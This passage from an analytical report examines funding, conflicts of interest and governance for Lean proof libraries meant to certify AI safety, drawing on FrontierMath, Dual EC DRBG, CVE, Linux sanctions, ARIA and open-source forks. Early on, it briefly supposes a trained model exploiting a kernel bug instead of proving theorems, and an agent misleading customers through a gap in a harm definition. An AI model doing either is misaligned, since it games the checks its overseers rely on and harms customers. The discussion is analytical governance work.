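| Bug finder | Credit, and a sound kernel | It decides when to report a bug, or whether to |
| Subject of certificates | Certificates at low cost | It gains from definitions that its system already meets |

Amazon is the Lean FRO's largest known donor and a heavy user of Lean. It also sells an agent platform whose rule language it has verified in Lean. Harmonic is a donor and a heavy user. OpenAI publishes Lean proofs of its models' mathematical results, and its researcher reported some of the kernel bugs, but the Lean FRO doesn't name it as a donor. No company appears to hold all five roles yet, since nobody certifies frontier AI systems this way.

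Some of these interests help other users. According to the Lean FRO's website, Google DeepMind used Lean to build AlphaProof, a system trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Such a model could learn to exploit a bug in Lean's kernel instead of proving theorems, so its trainer has a good reason to want any such bug fixed.

Training could also reveal a gap in a definition. Suppose a developer rewards an AI agent for earning money without causing harm as the library defines it, and the definition leaves out financial loss. The agent may learn to mislead customers, and its certificate will still be valid. The developer may be the first to notice because it trains the agent, but it has a reason to keep quiet, since a stricter definition could force it to retrain the agent to keep the certificate.

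### The two jobs of Lean's chief architect

De Moura joined Amazon in 2023, the year he co-founded the Lean FRO, so his conflict of interest predates Amazon's gift by about three years. As chief architect, he should act for all of Lean's users, but his employer sells products it has verified with Lean. In March 2026 he told Gigante (2026), in *From SMT Solvers to Lean and the Future of Automated Reasoning*, that Amazon had more than 200 people working on formal methods, the field that includes machine-checked proofs of software, and that the Lean FRO was always working to stay funded. Amazon announced its gift four months later.

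In November 2025 the Lean FRO listed de Moura, Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University, and Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research as its three directors. Its five strategic advisers included de Moura and another Amazon employee, Simone Severini. According to Convergent Research's *Leonardo de Moura*, he was still on the board in May 2026 and served as chief architect "in his spare time". In September 2026 the Lean FRO's About page gave both of his jobs but didn't list a board, so it is unclear whether he has kept his seat since Amazon's gift.

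Leo de Moura's two jobs are not secret, and the Lean community's *Admin team* page also mentions his Amazon post. But it isn't always clear which organisation he is speaking for. In July 2026 he joined Byron Cook for the Computer Weekly interview about Amazon's gift, which called him "AWS' de Moura". When he argued there for developing Lean in an independent nonprofit, he was an employee of the donor supporting an organisation he leads. All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (2026) describes Lean as "founded and led by Amazonian Leo de Moura". That sentence doesn't mention the nonprofit or Microsoft, where he created Lean.

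There is no sign that de Moura has favoured Amazon over other users. He had worked on Lean for ten years before joining Amazon, which needs Lean to be correct as much as anyone does. His two jobs could conflict if Amazon attached conditions to its next gift or wanted engineers to work on a feature that few other users needed. The Lean FRO's public pages contain no rule about when he must withdraw from a decision because of a conflict of interest, though the organisation may have a private one.

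Another board could handle some of these decisions. The Lean FRO operates under Convergent Research, and ProPublica's *Convergent Research Inc* lists five board members for 2024, none of them de Moura. Convergent also depends less on Amazon than the Lean FRO does. Its revenue in 2024 was $72.4 million, and a $15 million gift would be about a fifth of that. American nonprofits report on their tax returns whether they have a written conflict-of-interest policy, but Lean's users couldn't learn from a "yes" which decisions de Moura has to leave to others.

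### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

OpenAI has already paid for a test of its own models. In November 2024, the research nonprofit Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems it created to measure AI systems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it can't share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

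Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, the first four versions of the benchmark's paper didn't mention OpenAI. The fifth, dated 20 December, thanked OpenAI for its support.

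The post's author believed that most of the mathematicians who wrote problems expected only Epoch to use them. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* repeats this claim, but it is one person's impression. Replying to the post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch called the lack of openness a mistake and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming its funder. Epoch later said that the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. Besiroglu admitted that Epoch had told only some of them, so OpenAI's terms explain only part of the secrecy.

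OpenAI also had the solutions to most of the problems. Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement not to train models on them. But one reader of the post pointed out that a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. If it can run the test whenever it likes, it can try many small experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. Its rivals would get only an occasional result from Epoch. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this or broke the agreement.

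Epoch's main safeguard was a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch was still preparing it in January 2025. A model with a true success rate of 25% would usually score between about 13% and 37% on a set that small, so the holdout could expose a large unfair advantage but could easily miss a small one. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10%. The gap between Epoch's score and OpenAI's isn't evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had tested a different version in December and allowed more computing time, but it shows why people wanted a result from someone other than OpenAI.

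Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It continued to work for OpenAI, and its *Our funding* page lists two further projects for the company in 2026, an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for a set of open problems. The page gives amounts for most donations but not for contracts with companies, and may omit contracts worth less than $30,000.

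The same page shows why a funder's share of donations is a poor measure of conflict of interest. Epoch depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that has provided about $47.8 million (96%) of the $50.1 million in donations with stated amounts. Yet the FrontierMath dispute was about OpenAI, which the page lists as a client, not a donor. The dispute arose because the test was used on OpenAI's own models.

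The problem of secret answers mostly doesn't apply to machine-checked proofs, because anyone can rerun a public proof and knowing the theorem in advance isn't cheating. It could apply to the data behind a world model. If a car maker supplies the braking measurements for a shared library, it can design its car around them before its rivals see them. The problem of hidden funding applies more directly, because a library's version history shows who wrote a definition but not who paid for it.

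### Sponsored drug trials and credit ratings

In medicine, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with and without the manufacturer's sponsorship. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. At a ratio of 1.27, if 50 out of 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

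The usual measures of study quality didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of them, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment). A company can instead influence a result by comparing its treatment with a weak rival, choosing a convenient measure of success, or selecting which findings to publish. It may also sponsor trials mainly of treatments that already look promising, which would produce some of the difference without any bias.

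A library could have the same problem if its proofs were flawless but the definition they relied on was chosen to suit the funder. Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in others, and a company could likewise describe a narrow theorem as proof that its product is "safe". The ratio of 1.27 doesn't transfer to libraries, though, because nobody has compared the definitions that companies pay for with independent ones, and a proof can be redone with a different definition more cheaply than a drug trial can be rerun with a different measure of success.

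Credit ratings are a closer match for certificates, because the company that sells a bond usually pays for its rating. Investors used to pay, but Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, a 2012 paper by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, uses this gap to compare the two agencies. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's for the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. This is good evidence that who pays affects the ratings, although it doesn't show whose ratings were more accurate.

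A formal model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In another 2012 paper, *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, bundles of debt that banks divide into safer and riskier slices. A leading rating agency used a model to calculate how much of each bundle should get the top rating, AAA, and then often increased that amount. Bundles with larger increases later had worse downgrades. The agency's calculations could all have been correct, because the trouble came from what its staff added afterwards.

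With machine-checked proofs, a certifier can't overrule the kernel in this way, but it can accept a generous world model, and a manufacturer can look for the certifier that accepts the most generous one. Suppose a car must stop within 30 m, and three certifiers assume that cars brake at 5, 6 and 7 m/s². If only the third would certify the car, the manufacturer would choose that certifier. A shared library would prevent this by giving all three the same braking value, but the manufacturer would then gain much more from controlling that value.

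### Remedies and how they can fail

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy, but it can backfire. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested it for their 2005 paper *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received advice from somebody who had seen the jars up close. The experimenters paid some advisers for accurate estimates and others for high ones, and told some of the estimators how they were paying the advisers. The averages were roughly as follows:

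| Advisers earned more if the estimate was | Did the estimator know? | Advice | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | Yes | $16 | $14 |
| High | No | $20 | $17 |
| High | Yes | $24 | $18 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, by about $6 instead of $3. But the advisers exaggerated by even more, so the final estimates still rose. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerate partly to offset the expected discount, and partly because disclosure makes them feel freer to mislead people who have been warned.

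A certificate's buyer is in a similar position to those estimators if the funder has private test data and the buyer doesn't. A buyer who knew that Amazon or OpenAI had paid for a definition still wouldn't know how wrong it was. Disclosure works better with people who can act on it. A FrontierMath contributor who knew about OpenAI's involvement could have refused to write problems, and a maintainer who knows who paid for a definition can ask for the underlying data. It would help if each proposed definition named its funder, because few people will look up every author's biography.

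Recusal works best when the decision is narrow. De Moura could easily recuse himself from votes on Amazon's gifts, leaving two other directors to decide. But Amazon uses Lean so widely that recusing himself from every decision that affects the company would leave him little to do as chief architect. Recusal also doesn't stop colleagues from guessing what an absent leader would want. At CSLib, where three of the six steering committee members have ties to Amazon, a strict recusal rule would halve the committee whenever Amazon's interests came up.

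The Institute of Medicine's 2009 report addressed the same shortage of unconflicted experts for panels that write treatment guidelines. It recommended that panels generally exclude people with conflicts or, where that isn't possible, limit them to a small minority and have a chair with no conflict. A library could adopt this rule for definitions used in safety certificates and still let the funder's engineers present evidence and answer questions.

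Separate reviewers are easier to find for proofs than for definitions. In September 2026 the Lean FRO released con-leche, an external proof checker that comes with a Lean proof of its consistency. The checker is useful even though it shares funders with Lean, but a second opinion on a definition is worth less if both reviewers depend on the same donor.

The best evidence for paying reviewers through a third party comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported in their 2013 paper *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some of the 473 factories in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and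 had other people recheck a sample of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result doesn't show how much the central pool achieved on its own. Pollution, like a car's braking, also has a true value that someone can measure again, whereas rechecking the definition of harm would produce only another opinion.

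A library could copy much of this arrangement by having certified companies pay into a pool that pays randomly chosen reviewers. Convergent Research already receives money on the Lean FRO's behalf, but donors can still decline to renew their gifts. In Gujarat, the law required audits, so factories couldn't avoid them by withholding payment. A library can't make a company that wants a certificate pay into the pool unless a regulator, insurer or large customer refuses to accept certificates from outside it.

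## Governments as main funders and neutrality between states

A government can also be a library's main funder, and it has powers that no company has. It can attach legal conditions to its money, and it can stop paying because an election changed its priorities. Its sanctions laws can bar people from working together, even on projects it has never funded. It also decides which certificates a product needs. A manufacturer that dislikes a company's definition of safe braking can look for another library, but if the law requires the government's definition, the manufacturer must use it or stay out of the market.

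Nobody appears to have documented a government misusing a proof library, so the best evidence comes from other shared software and standards.

### The random-number standard Dual EC DRBG

Encryption software needs random numbers that outsiders can't guess. In 2006, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included a generator called Dual EC DRBG in a standard, according to iTnews' *NIST formally chops NSA-tainted random number generator*. The generator relies on two fixed points on a curve, P and Q. By most accounts, they came from the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spy agency.

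A simplified version shows the danger. The generator keeps a secret number s. In each round it calculates two new points, sP and sQ. It turns sP into its next secret number and releases sQ as its output. Nobody knows a practical way to work out s from sQ. But suppose that whoever chose the constants picked Q and a number d, and then set P = dQ. Anyone who knows d can take one output and calculate

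d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP.

That gives them the generator's next secret number, which lets them compute every later output. The real generator drops 16 bits of each output, but an attacker then has only about 65,000 possibilities to try.

Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out this weakness in 2007, but they couldn't tell whether anyone knew d. A proof that the generator was secure would have had to assume that nobody did, and as with the braking constant, no checker could confirm the assumption. The braking constant is easier to challenge because engineers can measure a car, whereas studying P and Q doesn't reveal whether somebody kept d.

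The standard remained in place until 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked secret documents. Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) reported that the documents suggested the NSA had deliberately sabotaged the generator. The Benton Institute's summary adds that, according to the documents, the NSA "became the sole editor" of the standard. Techdirt's *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations* (2014) describes a $10 million payment from the NSA to the security company RSA, which made Dual EC DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product.

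NIST dropped the generator from a draft in April 2014 and from the final text in 2015 (NIST, 2015). It also reviewed how it develops cryptographic standards.

Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA kept the secret value d, but the possibility was enough to make the generator unacceptable. That is a good reason to define control by what a funder could do. The maintainers of a proof library could reduce this risk by accepting only cryptographic constants that outsiders can regenerate from a published procedure, such as one that starts from the digits of π. This rule wouldn't help with a definition of harm, but such a definition has no secret key, and critics can at least read all of it.

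### The near-lapse of the CVE list

A government can also put a shared resource at risk without meaning to. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that everyone knows they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the list with money from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract was about to run out. It told KrebsOnSecurity that its existing list of vulnerabilities would stay online but no new ones would be added after 16 April (*Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025). Yosry Barsoum of MITRE predicted damage to national databases, emergency response and critical infrastructure.

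CISA found the money at the last moment. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* puts the contract at $57.8 million and the extension at 11 months, to March 2026. CISA's Hartman later denied that there had been a funding problem and blamed "a contract administration issue" that officials had resolved before the contract lapsed. If he is right, an administrative problem at one agency nearly stopped a service that much of the world relied on, even though nobody wanted to end it.

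Members of the CVE board responded by announcing a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, which Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year* (2025) describes as an attempt to keep the programme stable and independent. The foundation planned to combine public and private money, though CPO Magazine reported that this seemed to conflict with CISA's own plans. The European Union launched a separate database, and some private firms reserved blocks of CVE numbers. A 2022 EU law had already called for the European database, although daily.dev's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* presents both moves as responses to the scare.

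The funding now looks safer. Brumfield reported in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (March 2026) that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract to remove the expiry date. Her sources said the programme appeared to have moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. But even board members can't see the contract, so users have to take this largely on trust, and the programme still depends on CISA.

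A funding gap would do less harm to a proof library in one respect, because existing proofs would still check. But repairs might stop. If funding had lapsed during Lean's run of soundness bugs in 2026, certifiers could have been left with a kernel that accepted false proofs.

### The Python Software Foundation's refused grant

In January 2025, the Python Software Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the Python programming language, applied for government money for the first time. According to Techzine's *Python Foundation declines substantial grant*, the foundation wanted to fix structural security weaknesses in Python and in PyPI, the service from which programmers download Python packages. The US National Science Foundation recommended the project for a $1.5 million grant, which Linuxiac says would have covered two years.

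The Python Software Foundation announced in October 2025 that it had withdrawn its proposal for a US government grant. The grant agreement would have required it to affirm that it would run no programmes promoting diversity, equity and inclusion during the grant. *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal to US government grant* explains that this condition applied even to programmes run without government money. The foundation couldn't agree because its mission includes supporting a diverse, international community of programmers.

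A government might defend such a condition by arguing that a grant for security work lets the recipient spend other money on activities the government opposes. This argument has some merit, but it would also allow the main funder of a proof library to set terms for work that other donors paid for.

Willison (2025), in *27th October 2025*, puts the foundation's annual budget at less than $6 million. The grant would have brought in $750,000 a year, more than an eighth of that. *Python plan to boost software security foiled by Trump admin's anti-DEI rules* reports that the board still voted unanimously to withdraw its application. It adds that The Carpentries, which teaches computing skills to researchers, had withdrawn its own application a few months earlier.

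Refusing was easier because the foundation had never relied on this money. If it had already spent a year paying engineers from the grant, rejecting a new condition would probably have meant dismissing them. Payment in advance would normally protect a library from such pressure, but not if the government could reclaim money already spent. The refusal also deprived Python's users of $1.5 million of security work.

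The condition didn't concern Python's code, so it wouldn't have given the government control over what Python contained. A condition on who may maintain a library would come much closer to giving a government that control.

### Sanctions and the Linux maintainers

In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux operating system, removed 11 Russians from its list of maintainers. In the published change, which It's FOSS reproduces, he gave only "various compliance requirements" as the reason and wrote that they could return with "sufficient documentation". The Record's *Linux creator approves de-listing of several kernel maintainers associated with Russia* reports that it was unclear who had made the decision. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the removals and pointed to the sanctions on Russia.

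Another developer, James Bottomley, gave a fuller explanation. According to Tux Machines' *Linus Torvalds affirms expulsion of Russian maintainers* (2024), he cited advice from lawyers for the US-based Linux Foundation that people who worked for companies on a US Treasury sanctions list could not be maintainers. To return, a developer would need evidence that they did not work for such a company.

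The Insider looked up some of the removed maintainers' email addresses. One belonged to a subsidiary of the state-owned bank Sberbank and another to a Russian equipment maker. A third was at mail.ru, where anyone can open an account, so it is little evidence of who the maintainer worked for.

None of these accounts describes a direct order from American officials, and the government didn't need to fund Linux to have this effect. Linux's open licence still let people in Russia copy and change the code, but it couldn't protect their positions as maintainers.

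The same could happen to Lean's libraries. Convergent Research, which houses the Lean FRO, and Renaissance Philanthropy, which runs the Mathlib Initiative, are both American nonprofits, and Microsoft owns GitHub, where the code is stored. If the US imposed sanctions on a Mathlib maintainer's university, these organisations might have to cut that person off, even if the other 27 maintainers objected. Mathlib's practice of letting maintainers choose new maintainers would not prevent this. The Linux maintainers who were removed initially got only one vague sentence of explanation. A library's governance rules can't override the law, but they could require whoever removes a maintainer to publish the legal reason and give the maintainer a way to contest it.

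### RISC-V's move to Switzerland

One possible remedy is to move the library's legal home. RISC-V is an open standard for the basic instructions a computer chip carries out. It began with Pentagon support, and the foundation that managed it was registered in Delaware. Members outside the US worried that American trade restrictions might cut them off.

The RISC-V Foundation announced at its December 2018 summit that it intended to move. In a November 2019 interview in South China Morning Post's *US-based chip tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*, its chief executive, Calista Redmond, said its work had faced no restrictions so far, but that members around the world would be "a lot more comfortable" if it weren't incorporated in the US. The foundation denied that any one country or government had prompted the move, according to Tom's Hardware's *RISC-V Plans to Move From the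 US to Switzerland*. It is now a Swiss association, RISC-V International, which says it takes no political position on behalf of any region.

CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* reports that RISC-V membership rose from 236 in 2019 to more than 4,600 in 2025, with the board split among the US, China and Europe. This growth is consistent with foreign members feeling safer after the move to Switzerland, but doesn't establish that they did. Design & Reuse's *RISC-V Foundation moves to Switzerland* (2019) gives 325 members in November 2019, including the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei. If both counts for 2019 are right, membership was already growing quickly before the move. Interest in cheaper, more flexible chips could also explain much of the later growth.

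The move had limited effect because the foundation didn't own the technology, so it had no central asset to take out of American reach. An American company that uses RISC-V still has to follow American export rules, and a Chinese company has to follow Chinese ones. RISC-V International also gets operational support from the Linux Foundation, the American organisation whose lawyers advised on the Russian maintainers. The Linux Foundation's services can include accounting, membership management and computer infrastructure.

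Moving a proof library's legal home to Switzerland would make it harder for the US to give orders to the organisation that runs it, but the library's build servers, staff and main donor might all still be American.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The closest example of a government paying for shared safety-proof tools is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created to fund ambitious research. The programme, which Dalrymple originally directed, set out to build the kind of system that he and his colleagues had proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

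ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals from that February, offered £14.2 million for two parts of the toolkit. One would store world models and specifications and check several kinds of proof, including proofs in Lean. The other would help people write and inspect them. Teams had to release their software under both the MIT and Apache 2 licences, so that users could choose either, and their other work under a Creative Commons licence that requires only credit. Teams that patented anything had to promise not to use the patent aggressively.

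ARIA chose these terms because it hoped the tools would become the platform for a "global assurance mechanism" that several parties could use to check whether AI systems followed internationally agreed norms. The terms suit that purpose, since neither a later British government nor a contractor could easily take the code back. But they don't specify who decides what goes into the official version. ARIA also kept some ordinary powers of a national funder. It generally required more than half of the work to take place in the UK, and it could end each project after the first 12 months.

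It asked much more of the organisation that would run the machine-learning strand. That organisation would adapt powerful AI models to produce world models, plans and proofs, and ARIA feared that others could misuse the results. In April 2025, ARIA offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to spend 3.5 months writing proposals, and warned that it might choose none of them. The main award, which ARIA opened to applications in June, was £18 million for one organisation. Applicants had to meet several conditions:

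- The organisation had to be a British nonprofit. An AI company could set one up, but only with a separate board and legal structure.
- The board's sole mission had to be ensuring that decisions about the technology served humanity and society at large.
- Applicants had to explain how they would make important features, such as nonprofit status, as hard as possible to change.
- At least £3.6 million, or 20% of ARIA's award, had to come from elsewhere, and applicants needed a plan for becoming independent of ARIA.

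These conditions went further than anything on the public record for the Lean FRO, but the funding rule was modest. An organisation that raised only the minimum would have received £18 million of its £21.6 million from ARIA, or 83%. If one donor had given the rest, the sum of squared shares would have been 0.72, well above every estimate for the Lean FRO.

The conditions also favoured British interests. Applicants had to explain how the organisation would remain an asset to the UK. A question about joint international work mentioned only countries exempt from a British security check on foreign researchers in sensitive subjects, a group that includes the US but not China.

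ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple said he had come to expect ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. Shortly before applications closed, he told ARIA's chief technology officer, who suggested stopping the process at once, that he would probably select nobody. The chief executive agreed to stop it.

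The reasoning was sound enough, given how quickly AI models were improving, and ARIA had warned applicants that it might fund nobody. It moved the £18 million to the open toolkit, but the decision also removed the new organisation that, under the June plan, would have taken over maintenance of the toolkit's code in August or September 2027. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, lists the toolkit's maintenance and governance among the questions the programme still has to answer. The programme finishes at the end of 2027.

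By 12 November 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed the machine-learning strand as cancelled. The agency was instead accepting proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs, under a call it had opened in September and could pause or close early.

### What rival states would need from a certificate

ARIA has also become less hopeful about international agreement. Ammann writes that timely consensus on using such safety systems to control powerful AI has become less likely. Rival governments might still accept some of each other's certificates without agreeing on everything, because a certificate makes several separate claims:

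| Claim | How another state could check it | What could stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The proof is valid | Run its own checker | A secret bug in the checker |
| The proof is about this system | Inspect the system | The developer or its government refuses access |
| The world model is accurate | Repeat the measurements | Some things, such as human behaviour, are hard to measure |
| The specification asks for enough | Read it and decide | The two states want different things |

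Suppose an American company wants China to accept a certificate for an AI system that manages a power grid. China could copy the library, write its own checker and run it on its own computers, so it wouldn't have to trust Amazon, the Lean FRO or the US government about whether the proof was valid. But it would have to worry that an American agency knew of a bug in its checker and was keeping it secret, as the NSA might have kept d. Each state would therefore want a checker that its rival hadn't seen.

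A valid proof could still be about a different system from the one in use. Ammann raises this problem and suggests that cryptographic methods, which need more work, might eventually let a developer show that the proof applies to the system in use without revealing private details. Until then, a foreign government will probably need access to the system, and even allies can't count on that. In September 2026, reports emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* traces the claim to two anonymous sources who spoke to Politico, but the institute confirmed that nobody outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

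On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that access would continue, but said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

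The two states could independently measure the physical facts that the world model describes. If one believed that a transformer failed at 120°C and the other at 140°C, they could test some transformers. It would be harder to settle how customers or grid operators would behave, but the states could at least compare their predictions with what happened.

The two states may never agree on the specification, but they don't always need to. Suppose one state counts only deaths as harm, while the other counts deaths and financial losses. A proof that the system causes neither deaths nor financial losses would satisfy both states. The library could store the two definitions under separate names, with a machine-checked theorem that anything safe under the second is also safe under the first. Neither state would have to let the other edit its definition.

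That solution works only when a single system can meet both requirements. If one state required an AI system to report certain users to the police and the other prohibited such reports, the developer would have to build two versions and get a separate certificate for each.

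## Forking as a check on a dominant funder

A fork is a copy of a library that other people develop separately under their own control. Lean and its main libraries are open source, so anyone who objects to a funder's actions may start one. How far this makes capture harmless, as some people think it does, depends on how hard it is for users to take a copy and leave. Leaving a proof library involves a difficulty that leaving most software doesn't.

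### What counts as a fork

Robles and González-Barahona (2012), in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, require four things of a fork: a new name, a copy of the code, separate infrastructure such as a website and repository, and a separate group of developers. Three other arrangements look similar:

| | What people do | Who controls the definitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mirror | Copy the library and keep the copy identical | The original maintainers |
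| Downstream extension | Import the library and add to it | The original maintainers, except for the additions |
| Rewrite | Write new code that does the same job | The new developers |
| Fork | Copy the library and then change the copy | The new developers |

Tau Ceti, the library of AI-written mathematics, is a downstream extension of Mathlib. If Mathlib's maintainers changed a definition, Tau Ceti would receive the change with its next update. Its developers could delay this by staying on an old version of Mathlib, but they would also miss later corrections.

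The website GitHub uses the word more loosely, for any copy that a user makes on the site, even if the user only wants to suggest a small fix. Ecosyste.ms' *The Lean Computer Science Library (CSLib)* lists 79 forks of CSLib in this sense, so the figure doesn't show how many rivals CSLib has. GitHub also misses some copies. *Forking Without Clicking* (2020) reports that GitHub doesn't label several full copies of Linux's history as forks, because developers made them with a different tool.

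### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). An open licence makes exit possible, and the prospect of exit can make complaints more effective. *Governance without rules* argues that some open-source projects do well under a dictator for this reason. Nyman and Lindman (2013), in *Code Forking, Governance, and Sustainability in Open Source Software*, likewise treat the right to fork as a form of governance.

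The database program Redis is a possible example. In March 2024 the company that owns Redis replaced its open licence with more restrictive ones. Eight days later, a group of contributors launched a fork called Valkey. In May 2025 the company added an open-source licence, though it was stricter than the original. The fork may have influenced that decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

Hirschman also warned that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality often leave first. If the strictest certifiers moved to a fork, the official library would lose its best critics.

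Forking protects users from a captured proof library only if they have the right to copy it, people to maintain the copy, dependent projects willing to move, and certifiers who will accept the result. The right to copy is the easiest to establish. Lean and CSLib both use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and change the code. The New Stack's *Why Open Source Forking Is a Hot-Button Issue* (2024) explains that an owner can put later versions under a different licence but can't withdraw the licence from code it has already released. But the licence covers only what the owner has published, so a fork of the braking library would get the value of *a* but not necessarily the track measurements behind it.

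Users also have to notice that something is wrong. Redis announced its new licence, but a funder that slanted a definition would have no reason to announce it. Even a publicly known change often doesn't lead to a lasting fork. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counted about 18 projects that software companies had moved from open to restrictive licences since 2018, and found only five lasting forks. MongoDB, the database whose 2018 licence change began the trend, had none.

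### Who maintained OpenTofu and Valkey

Another of those five forks is OpenTofu. It comes from Terraform, a program for setting up cloud computing services, which its owner, HashiCorp, moved to a restrictive licence in August 2023. Foster's 2024 paper and her later talk, *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (2026), show that the two forks began with very different groups of people. The figures include only people who made at least five commits:

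| | OpenTofu, from Terraform | Valkey, from Redis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside contributors to the original in the year before the licence change | 2, with 1% of commits | 12, with 54% of commits |
| Contributors to the fork in its first year | 31, at 11 organisations | 52, at 13 companies |
| How many of them had worked on the original | 0 | 22 |

Valkey's founders already knew the Redis code. Techzine's *Valkey the open source Redis fork built for true community governance* reports that two of Redis's five maintainers had worked outside the company. OpenTofu's developers had to learn Terraform's code from scratch, which they managed because several companies paid them to. A fork can therefore survive without experienced maintainers, but somebody has to pay new developers while they learn the code.

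Both forks have attracted many users. AWS, which sells a Valkey service, claims in *Valkey turns two* that Valkey has had more than 100 million downloads through the software service Docker and that customers have moved hundreds of thousands of database clusters to Valkey. It also claims that Valkey's developers work at roughly double the pace of Redis's. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found a much smaller gap, with Valkey's developers making slightly more commits in all but two months of the previous year. AWS counted accepted changes and contributors instead of commits, which may explain some of the difference.

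OpenTofu was close to 10 million downloads from GitHub, according to Cloud Native Now's *OpenTofu Project Adds OCI Registry to Share and Reuse Components*. Automated systems often download the same program repeatedly, so this figure is a poor guide to the number of users. *Terraform, OpenTofu and Pulumi* (2026), a personal blog post that cites unnamed surveys, puts OpenTofu's share at about 12% of practitioners. If that's roughly right, a fork can last for years while most users stay with the original.

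A single company can also dominate a fork. Spacelift employees wrote 55% of the lines added to OpenTofu in its first year. Amazon has 30 contributors to Valkey by RedMonk's count, more than any other company. Amazon also created OpenSearch, a fork of the search program Elasticsearch, and owned it for more than three years before handing it to the Linux Foundation.

In the Valkey and OpenSearch forks, Amazon was one of the large companies with the money to break away from a smaller company, but it is the largest known donor to the Lean FRO. Anyone who wanted to fork Lean to escape Amazon's influence would need other rich backers, and the most likely ones are AI companies with their own products to certify.

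Lean itself resembles Terraform, because the Lean FRO's engineers do most of the work and outsiders who forked it would have a lot to learn. Mathlib is more like Redis. Most of its maintainers have university or research posts, so a fork could begin with people who know the library well.

### The Lean 3 community fork

Lean's users maintained a fork of Lean 3 for about four years. The community had rejected a fork in 2018 because Lean 3 was still changing and a copy would have struggled to keep up. By February 2019, de Moura and Ullrich were developing Lean 4 in private. Carneiro (2019) described Lean 3 as "essentially abandoned" in *Lean Community Fork*, which opened a public discussion of whether to continue it.

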